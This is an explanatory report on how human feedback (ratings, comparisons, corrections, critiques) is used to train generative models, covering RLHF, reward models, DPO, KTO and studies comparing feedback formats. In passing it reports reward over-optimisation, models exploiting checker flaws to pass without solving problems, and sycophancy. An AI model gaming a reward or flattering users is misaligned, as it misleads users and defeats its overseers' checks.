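# Human feedback in training: how its form affects the quality of generative AI outputs

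## How does human feedback change a generative model?

A generative model is a program that produces text, code, images or other material in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers build a language model, which writes text, by training it to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. This makes the model fluent but does not make it answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training a Llama model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

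Part of that further training uses human feedback. People judge what a model produces, and developers use the judgements to change the model. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying problem as a mismatch of objectives. Next-word prediction captures the statistics of language, while a user has a particular goal that often nobody can write down as a formula. The paper's example is a request for something funny, where no formula exists but most people can tell which of two jokes is better.

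### One turn of the loop

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a loop that begins with sampling answers from a language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, and repeats, so the same prompt can produce many answers. Developers collect several answers per prompt and show them to raters, who may be contractors, experts or crowd workers.

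Training needs far more judgements than people can give, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, on the judgements they have. It predicts, as a single number, how much a rater would like a given answer to a prompt. The generative model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in answers that score better than expected and lowers it for those in answers that score worse.

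*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a final training stage that used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The feedback came only from a reward model, which the team had fitted to human rankings of outputs for 33,000 other prompts. Any error in the reward model therefore passes directly into the finished model, and training too hard against it leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. In practice, most of the team's comparisons covered outputs from early models, and only some covered outputs from models that had already been through the loop.

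### What each form of feedback records

Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg with a soft yolk, and the model answers, "Put the egg in boiling water for twelve minutes, then cool it under the tap." Twelve minutes gives a hard yolk. The table shows what each form of feedback might record about this answer.

| Form | What the record might hold | What a learner can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2 out of 5 | A level, at most 2.3 bits, with no reason attached |
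| Comparison | A rival answer, "six minutes", wins | An order, at most 1 bit, with no strength |
| Correction | "twelve" becomes "six" | The place of the error and a replacement for it |
| Written critique | "Twelve minutes sets the yolk. The cooling advice is fine." | A reason, which training must still convert into better answers |
| Implicit feedback | The user writes back: "Mine came out hard." | A hint from someone who tried the advice, though most users leave vaguer traces |

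A bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question when yes and no are equally likely. A comparison has two outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, and less when the result is predictable. A rating on a five-point scale carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and less in practice because one rater's 2 may be another's 3. Ranking several answers at once yields more, up to 4.6 bits for four answers (24 possible orders) and 18.5 bits for nine (362,880 orders).

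The size of a message in bits doesn't measure how useful it is. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) reports an attempt to measure usefulness on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people judged each pair of answers by choosing one, scoring the difference and explaining their judgment in writing. A simple statistical model was used to predict the majority's choice. One person's choice provided most of the information needed for the prediction, and the scores and explanations added little. But the target was a two-way choice, which favours comparisons. When the same method was used to predict how strongly someone preferred an answer, the written explanations added about 0.9 bits beyond the choice, and about zero once the researchers shuffled them among raters. The survey concludes that the value of a form of feedback depends on the goal. A comparison is enough to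 indicate a general direction, but finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning requires richer feedback.

### From comparisons to a score

Comparisons are the most common form in large-scale training, and turning them into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and sets

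P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two scores are equal, A wins half the time. A gap of 1 means A wins 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fixed the zero point in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by shifting all scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0.

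To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the preference pairs. Suppose the model currently scores A higher than B by 1. If the rater also chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the scores are adjusted about 2.7 times as strongly. A single comparison doesn't show how strong a preference is, but many together can. If A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap between their scores will be close to 1. That gap will be the same whether 100 raters all find A slightly better but choose inconsistently, or 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B.

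It also implies that raters almost never err when one answer is far better, but people misclick and misread at any gap. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The chance that the rater picks the better answer is then 71% at a gap of 1 and never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

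Rankings can be used in the same formula once they are split into pairs. Raters for Ouyang and colleagues ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Because these pairs overlap heavily, shuffling them all into one dataset made the reward model overfit (fit the quirks of its training data) within a single pass. The team had to process all the pairs from a prompt together instead.

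### Keeping the model near its starting point

If the update chased reward alone, the model would drift towards whatever odd outputs the reward model happens to overrate. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. Write π for the model in training, π_base for the starting model and y for an answer. Training then maximises

average of r(y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_base).

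The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

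The best model is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. The objective equals a constant minus λ times the KL divergence between π and π*, and that divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical.

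A smaller λ lets the reward change the model's outputs more. Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a mediocre one 90% of the time, and the good one scores higher by 1. The good answer's share rises to 23% with λ = 1, 45% with λ = 0.5, and above 99.9% with λ = 0.1. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre answer higher, the same formula would raise that answer's share instead. An answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its reward, so in this idealised picture feedback only reweights what the model could already produce. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as updating beliefs on evidence, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

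Most papers use β for the penalty weight, but some use it for the inverse, so raising β can weaken optimisation in one paper and strengthen it in another. In this report, λ is always the penalty weight, and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

### Shorter routes from judgement to model

Supervised fine-tuning is the oldest and simplest method. Developers collect good answers and train the model to reproduce them by the same next-token prediction used in pretraining, usually scoring it only on the answer's tokens and not the prompt's. The answers may be demonstrations that people wrote from scratch or corrected model outputs. Critiques can also be used to produce them. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model revises its own output using a person's comment, a scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the comment, and the developers fine-tune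 on the selected revisions. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation treats all departures from the example alike, whether the model invents a fact or picks a different synonym. The model also learns to copy any bad examples in the data. Nearly every developer still starts with supervised fine-tuning because the later stages need a model that already answers questions.

Best-of-n leaves the generative model unchanged. The system draws n answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and shows the user the top one. With n = 16, the chance that at least one draw comes from the best tenth of the model's answers, by the reward model's own ranking, is 81%, but every request takes sixteen times the computation. To avoid repeating that extra computation on every request, developers can collect the top-scoring answers once and fine-tune the model on them, a procedure called rejection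 sampling.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can run the exact solution above backwards. If the best model follows from the reward, the reward follows from the best model: r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π_base(y)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so that awkward term cancels, and what remains is a loss one can compute from preference pairs and the two models' probabilities:

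−log σ( λ log[π(chosen)/π_base(chosen)] − λ log[π(rejected)/π_base(rejected)] ).

Each update in direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Without that weighting, the text could degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO training as simpler and more stable. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Rafailov and colleagues matched or beat the reinforcement learning methods of the time. DPO became the standard open recipe from late 2023, after developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. Lambert judged in 2026 that reinforcement learning had nevertheless stayed ahead, despite its added complexity.

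### Where the method came from

Researchers had trained agents on human scores before, but the modern training loop dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. While the agent acted, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair, and a reward model trained on the comparisons so far. Each choice took three to five seconds. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

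Ziegler and colleagues applied the loop to language models in 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their models' summaries copied heavily from the source text, and their raters often disagreed with the researchers about quality. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, supervised raters more closely and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of their advantage over imitation at the 6.7-billion-parameter size.

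InstructGPT, built by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI in 2022, extended the method from one task to the range of requests customers typed. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the same method later that year, with small changes in how it collected the data.

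### What people still judge, and what programs check

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report published in September by the news site 404 Media, draws on leaked documents to describe how OpenAI still employs hundreds of contractors to judge ChatGPT's replies to real users. A contractor reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of generated replies. One guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors working to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

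Ouyang and colleagues noted that their raters had not written the prompts, so a rater might reward an answer to a question the user never meant to ask. The written summary in the middle stage at least records how the rater understood the request.

For some tasks, the reward now comes from a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3 introduced it under that name in 2024, in a small final stage of about 10,000 prompts that followed training on roughly a million preference pairs. It then became the main stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, followed by a last round that mixed checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. The developers of several newer models, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, first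 train separate specialist models with large amounts of reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model. AI models also supply many of the ratings and comparisons that people once gave. Human judgement matters most where no checker exists, which Lambert says is mainly for style, tone and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

### What "quality" means in a study

Whether feedback improves outputs depends on how a study measures improvement, and studies use at least four measures. The most direct is human preference, reported as a win rate against a fixed opponent or as an Elo score, which summarises how often a model's outputs win blind comparisons against those of many other models. Elo comes from chess and uses the same formula as Bradley-Terry, but in different units. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64%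 of the time. The second measure is correctness, meaning whether an answer is true or matches a known solution. The third is task completion, such as whether a program passes its tests. The fourth is evaluation by an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person.

The InstructGPT results show that raters' preferences and test scores can differ widely. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the much larger GPT-3, but it was slightly less truthful on a test of common misconceptions than a GPT-3 of its own size, although the larger InstructGPT models improved. Preference training also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, until the team mixed some of the original next-word training back in. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks. Those two models won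 only 27% and 30% of comparisons against a model trained to imitate the raters' demonstrations, while InstructGPT won 73% against the same model. Such collections consist mostly of classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers asked for.

Human preference ratings depend on the instructions that raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritise helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Automatic measures also have problems. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a model trained on the reward model to summaries optimised for ROUGE, a standard score that counts word overlap with a reference text. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* notes that a model can exploit a flaw in a checker and pass without solving the problem. AI judges can favour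 their own kind of output, and their verdicts vary with the wording of the instructions and the model version, so two studies that both report a "win rate" may have used quite different judges.

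## Do ratings and comparisons teach the same thing?

Suppose a rater scores four answers to the same prompt, giving A a 5, B and C a 4 each, and D a 2. Five of the six possible pairs have a winner: A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. B and C tie, and because standard Bradley-Terry training doesn't handle ties, developers usually discard that pair.

The five remaining pairs contain less information than the scores. Scores of 5, 2, 2 and 1 would produce the same five pairs, so the pairs don't show whether B and C were good or poor, or that A beat D by more than it beat B. A rater who compared the answers directly, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", would record some information about the size of these gaps, and might also notice a small difference between B and C that the five-point scale was too coarse to record. But the comparisons could still be the same if all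 four answers were useless.

Lambert notes that developers who train on comparisons often keep ratings as side information. But comparisons don't always work best. Rankings did poorly in a study with designers, discussed under "Is it better to have people correct an output than to rank it?".

### Learning from scores, pairs and thumbs

The usual way to learn from ratings is regression, which minimises the squared error between the reward model's score and the rater's. If A is rated 5 and B is rated 4, and the model predicts 3 for both, the loss is 4 for A and 1 for B, and training raises both predictions. The scores keep the meaning of the rating scale, so a developer can discard every answer below some threshold. This doesn't work with Bradley-Terry scores, which have no fixed zero. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a Bradley-Terry reward model whose scores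 on a standard test ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

Regression also makes the model learn raters' habits. If one rater's 4 is another's 3, squared error pulls the prediction for the same answer towards 3.5. If the two raters handled different prompts, the model may learn their habits as a difference in quality. These habits can vary widely. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that, of eight people rating a simulated agent's behaviour, some used only 4 rating levels and others as many as 12. A comparison largely avoids this problem because one person judges both answers by the same standard.

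Thumbs up or down are the crudest ratings, and they often come without a rival answer to the same prompt, which DPO needs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for them. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Write s for log(π(y)/π_base(y)), which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The loss is

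w · [1 − σ(λ(s − z))] for a good answer, and w · [1 − σ(λ(z − s))] for a bad one.

Here w is a weight and z is the reference point, an estimate of how far the whole model has moved from its starting point. Training lowers the loss by pushing good answers above z and bad ones below it. A change that makes the model drift everywhere also raises z, so it lowers the loss only slightly. If good answers are scarce, developers give them more weight. With ten bad answers for every good one, the recommended weight on good answers is 10 to 15 times the weight on bad ones.

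KTO also learns less than DPO from labels that strongly contradict the model's current scores. Suppose an answer has a thumbs up, but the model scores it far below the reference point, with λ(s − z) = −5. The slope of the KTO loss there is about 0.007, against a maximum of 0.25, so the example has almost no effect on training. For a DPO pair with an equivalent margin of −5, the slope is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. KTO's small slope is useful when the label was a misclick, but it also means the model learns little from correctly labeled examples that are hard.

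Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad answers and found that training on these with KTO matched or beat training on the pairs with DPO, for models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. It still reached 50.0% when KTO used only one answer from each pair. On a different dataset, an AI judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers in 63% of comparisons after KTO with one answer per prompt and in 60% after DPO, each with a margin of error of nearly 4 points. So unpaired labels can work as well as pairs, at least when they come from a comparison dataset. This may not hold for clicks from real users (see "Can the people who use a product train it?").

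*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) applied KTO to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) built on it to make reasoning models more factual.

### When people rate and compare the same answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons record the same underlying opinion. If they do, converting ratings into comparisons should lose little besides the ties. The study used answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. One group of 13 crowd workers rated answers singly from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs and could call a pair equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgements on each item, converted the ratings into comparisons, and checked whether these matched the direct comparisons.

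They disagreed in 59% of the human cases. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that did both tasks, disagreed with itself in 58%. (The paper's introduction gives these two figures the other way round.) Most of the human disagreement involves ties:

| Human judgements of the same pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both | 27.3% |
| Equal in both | 13.3% |
| Equal by rating, a winner by comparison | 27.5% |
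| A winner by rating, equal by comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Only one pair in seven was a real reversal. When both methods produced a winner, they agreed about two times in three.

Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since different workers did the rating and the comparing. In a separate check, Bansal and colleagues found that a single worker's comparisons agreed 63% of the time with the majority of three others, counting half credit when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table by the same rule also gives 63%. So the change of format may have added less disagreement than the headline figure suggests, although the table combines three workers on each side, which should have raised agreement above 63%. The results for GPT-3.5 are harder to explain by differences between people. It called far more pairs equal, partly because the researchers recorded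 a tie whenever it changed its choice after they swapped the order of the answers.

The team then trained one reward model on ratings and one on comparisons. GPT-3.5 supplied all the feedback because the human set was too small. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained system 39.2% and the comparison-trained system 45.1%. When people rated answers one at a time, the ratings-trained system gained 5 points over plain Alpaca and the comparison-trained system gained 4.3, a difference too small to mean much on 553 prompts. Anyone who had run only the comparison test would have reported a clear win for comparisons.

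### A matched test of the two reward models

Bansal and colleagues used crowd workers as raters but trained their models on feedback from an AI. Wang and colleagues, at Nvidia, used both ratings and comparisons from humans. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers. Each rater scored both answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose one of six options from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The raters couldn't choose a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid.

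This time the two records agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in helpfulness scores and the stated preference. It probably helped that the same people gave both judgements in one sitting, since someone who has just scored two answers 4 and 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. Comparisons still added information, because 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores had a preferred answer once the researchers had combined the raters' choices. The researchers trained on only about 7,000 pairs, after removing those where the raters disagreed widely or their average preference was near zero.

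The reward models all started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and were tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is the share of prompts for which the reward model picks the better answer, averaged over four categories.

| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, loss scaled by strength of preference | 92.7 |
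| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with the second stage's changes extrapolated | 94.1 |

Plain comparisons scored lowest, but most of the gap closed once the loss accounted for how strongly one answer was preferred. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of feedback matters little if training uses all the information in it. Combining ratings and comparisons gave slightly better results, which fits the finding that comparisons separate answers with equal ratings. The differences are small, though, and the team chose among saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores, so a gap of 0.3 points is weak evidence that one method is better. In earlier trials, Bradley-Terry models did worse when trained on pairs derived from ratings than on comparisons collected directly.

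### A more accurate reward model may not give better outputs

RewardBench measures how well a reward model picks between finished answers, not what a generative model learns from those picks. Wang and colleagues used their best reward model to train the same starting model in separate runs with two reinforcement learning algorithms. They tested the results on Arena Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts. The starting model scored 55.7. Training with PPO, which uses an extra network to estimate how well an answer should score, raised this to 58.6. Training with REINFORCE, which compared each answer's score with those of three others to the same prompt, raised it to 85.0 and made the answers 27% longer.

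Preference strength helped the reward model but made no visible difference to models trained directly on the pairs. Three versions of DPO, one without preference strength and two with it, scored between 52.6 and 52.9.

In *AIR* (2025), researchers had two AI models score the same sets of answers, then trained other models with DPO on the resulting pairs. The scorer with the higher RewardBench result (94.3 against 84.0) produced models that did 1.4 points worse on average across several tests. The best results came when the AI scored each answer on its own. This supports ratings, but only from AI raters, which may score more consistently than a group of people.

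*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in control tasks such as simulated walking and motorway driving. The researchers used six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a value for a whole group of similar situations) and comparisons of two descriptions. A program generated all the feedback from each task's true reward or from expert agents. For each type, the researchers trained reward models on 10,000 examples, then used those models to train agents in ten environments.

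Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons in many of these environments. Descriptions were usually best, though demonstrations were best in a swimming task. Adding noise hurt ratings and comparisons more than descriptions. A reward model's correlation with the true reward predicted the agent's performance poorly. In a task with a humanoid body, for example, agents came close to expert level with reward models that correlated weakly with the true reward. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single type in one task and gave no benefit in another.

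A simulation like this cannot show how people's feedback changes with its form. The ratings and comparisons came from the same hidden reward, so they could hardly contradict each other as Bansal's did. Every simulated rater used the same scale, and the program left out nearly equal pairs, which people find hardest to judge. A description took no more effort than a click, although a person would struggle to state the average value of a cluster of robot states. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise model is simple and that descriptions would be hard to collect. The eight-person study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* is somewhat reassuring, because performance dropped only slightly when human ratings replaced simulated ones.

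### Recording strength and ties

If much of what comparisons lose is the strength of a preference, raters can be asked to report it. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out that merging "better" with "slightly better" loses information. Developers have mostly used strength labels to adjust the Bradley-Terry loss. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the score gap, so a "significantly better" answer that led by about 3 points incurred the same loss as a tie would without the margin. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss for strong preferences, which has the effect of showing the model those comparisons several times. Both methods require someone to choose a number for "much better". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies margins to DPO and spaces the preference levels equally by default.

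The model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns from data the thresholds that divide score gaps into labels. With three labels and thresholds at −1 and 1, the probability of "about the same" is 46% when two answers have equal scores. If A leads by 2, the probabilities are 73% for "A is better", 22% for a tie and 5% for "B is better". Because ties are more likely when scores are close, a tie is evidence of a small gap.

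With a Llama model, this method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley-Terry. When it erred, it scored the wrong answer above the right one by a much smaller margin, though that may partly reflect a smaller overall range of scores. Its advantage over margin, scaling and similar adjustments was less consistent. Across three base models and two datasets, its main version had the best RewardBench average in three of six cases. Afsharrad and colleagues tested only reward models, so the effect on finished outputs is unknown. In *ResponseRank* (2025), one way of using preference strength matched ordinary Bradley-Terry on RewardBench with about 30% fewer pairs, but using the rater's response time as a sign of strength did not work.

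Training on ties also requires a suitable loss. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translation and summarisation worse, because the loss treats one response in every pair as better. Versions that assign a probability to ties avoided this decline and kept the model closer to its starting point.

Another option is to ask for only the best and worst answers in a set. For the four answers above, this gives the same five pairs as the ratings and leaves B and C unordered. There is little direct evidence on this format. The nearest test is *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in which experts spent 21 minutes comparing agents' behaviour in groups and 21 minutes comparing it in pairs. Group comparisons produced the better agent in seven of ten sessions.

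None of these scales shows whether both answers are bad. This matters because *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that results depend mainly on the chosen answer's quality and much less on the rejected one's. Nvidia's option to mark both answers invalid is a simple safeguard.

### Strength across different prompts

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that even a perfect record of which answer is better doesn't show how much better it is. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of a letter. Two developers agree on the better answer to each prompt, but one cares more about the medicine and the other about the letter. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method that uses only comparisons must give both developers the same model, and one of them will get the model they value less. The Bradley-Terry model,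 which estimates strength of preference from how often people choose each answer, doesn't help here, because nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer whether the correction concerned a typo or a drug dose.

Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five people gave more than 25,000 such prices, which added roughly 6–10% to the time per judgement. The researchers then built 401 small tests in which two models differed on only three prompts, so that a rater could say which model was better overall. Training on prices picked the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. However, nobody paid real money, and the method assumes that a dollar is worth the same on every prompt.

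In full training on a 7-billion-parameter model, using prices barely changed how often the model favoured the preferred answer (51.6%, against 51.1% with DPO). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by its price, the price-trained model scored 56.7% and the DPO model 52.8%. On cases that differed only in style, the price-trained model did worse than the DPO model, at 55.6% against 66.7%.

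## Is it better to have people correct an output than to rank it?

Correcting an output adds a new answer, whereas ranking or pricing outputs only gives information about answers a model has already produced. In the few studies that compared corrections with rankings directly, corrections usually produced better models for a similar amount of human time. Those studies are small, though, and DPO can fail on pairs of answers that differ by only a few words.

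### What a correction adds

Suppose one in a thousand of a model's answers is as good as a developer wants. A rater comparing two answers at a time will see such an answer in about one pair out of 500, and the other comparisons only rank weaker answers. Someone who edits an answer can supply the good version immediately. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) likens ranking to Darwin's theory of evolution, where selection works on traits that already exist in a population, and correction to Lamarck's, where individuals adapt and pass on the change.

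A correction also produces a pair of answers with fewer differences between them. Two answers generated separately may differ in length, tone, structure and accuracy, and the rater's choice doesn't show which difference mattered. Training on that pair pushes the model towards everything that sets the chosen answer apart, including features the rater never noticed, and it takes many pairs to average these out. When someone changes "twelve minutes" to "six minutes" in the egg recipe, developers can treat the corrected recipe as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one, so that the two differ only in the cooking time.

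Nobody has to pick a winner in such a pair, because developers assume that the edited version is better. That assumption is weaker when a model does the editing. Several of the studies below work this way to save time: a person marks or describes the fault, and a language model rewrites the output. (Training on the descriptions themselves is the subject of "How does a model learn from written critiques?")

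### Four ways for a designer to give feedback

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, ran the most direct comparison. The researchers, at Apple, had an open code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, write web pages for about 200 descriptions. It produced 32 pages for each, and the team kept the eight that an existing scoring model, UIClip, rated highest. Twenty-one professional designers then spent 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks, in random order:

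- Ranking: choose the better-designed of two screens.
- Commenting: type a list of criticisms of one screen.
- Sketching: draw boxes or points on the screen and attach a comment to each.
- Revising: edit the design directly in a drawing program.

The researchers turned all four kinds of feedback into preference pairs. For comments, a language model rewrote the page's code to address the criticisms, and the rewritten page became the chosen one. They treated sketches the same way, but gave the model the code behind each marked area along with the comment. For revisions, the designer's own version was the chosen one, so only the revisions are corrections made by a person.

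Six members of the research team checked the pairs by picking the better screen in each, without knowing which one the designer had preferred or which task had produced the pair.

| Task | Annotations | Time for each | Experts agreed | Agreements minus disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% | −17 |
| Commenting | 152 | 87 seconds | 57.3% | 22 |
| Sketching | 181 | 73 seconds | 63.6% | 49 |
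| Revising | 64 | 207 seconds | 76.1% | 33 |

The last column combines speed and reliability by applying each agreement rate to the full set of annotations. Designers ranked almost 17 times as fast as they revised, but agreement on the rankings was no better than chance, so the extra pairs added nothing. Sketching was less reliable than revising, but it yielded nearly three times as many pairs and so a larger surplus. Revisions come out slightly ahead of sketches, at 13 bits to 10, if one instead measures information in bits and treats each agreement rate as the chance that a label is right, because this measure gives reliability more weight.

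However, ranking is so fast that an agreement rate of just 52.3% would have matched sketching's surplus. The experts made 695 judgements, or about 174 per task, so each rate has a margin of error of around 7 points. The agreement test alone therefore can't show that ranking is the worst use of a designer's time.

The set-up also put ranking at a disadvantage, because the researchers kept only the top eight pages for each description, which removed most of the easy choices. When both screens were poor, designers had to choose the better starting point for repairs, whereas the experts chose the better design. The tasks also test different things, since two people must share a taste to agree on a ranking, but can agree on a revision as long as the second sees that the first improved something.

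### What the designers' feedback did to the model

The stronger evidence comes from training. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned UIClip on the designers' pairs to make a reward model. Qwen2.5-Coder then generated about 400,000 new pages, 32 per description, and the reward model scored them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder to prefer its highest-scoring page for a description over a random one.

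The same six people compared pages from the resulting models, again without knowing which was which. The model trained through sketches did best, and the one trained through revisions also beat the original. The models trained through comments and rankings did no better than the original or slightly worse, with rankings last. Training with UIClip without any designer feedback had also improved the original model, so the designers' rankings seem to have made UIClip worse at evaluating pages.

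This study used the corrected pages only to train the reward model. Qwen2.5-Coder learned from its own pages, so it could not have improved by imitating designs it would rarely produce. Clearer labels are the likelier explanation for the improvement.

Designers spent less than four hours in total on the sketches. The reward model built on them also improved two other Qwen models. The judges preferred pages from one of these, Qwen3-Coder, to pages from OpenAI's GPT-5, which was new at the time.

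All the judges were authors of the paper. They worked blind, but they had designed the feedback tools, and their taste decided both the agreement rates and the model results. They made 405 comparisons among six models, or about 27 for any two, so a 17–10 split between two models could easily be chance. They also judged only a screenshot of each page's opening view, so the results don't show whether the buttons worked. (Recordings of people using generated websites come up in "Can the people who use a product train it?")

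### Marking the faults in a text

The text equivalent of a sketch is a marked span, a stretch of words that a rater highlights as good or bad. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind of feedback in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Raters read long answers to factual questions and marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault.

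The reward model for relevance gave +1 or −1 after each clause, and the one for facts did so after each sentence. If an answer contained one false sentence, the penalty applied to that sentence. With a single score for the whole answer, the training algorithm would have had to infer which part had lowered the score.

Marking one answer took about six minutes, as did comparing four answers with each other, which gave six pairs. The comparisons were still harder to learn from. The reward model trained on them picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, while the reward model for missing information picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time.

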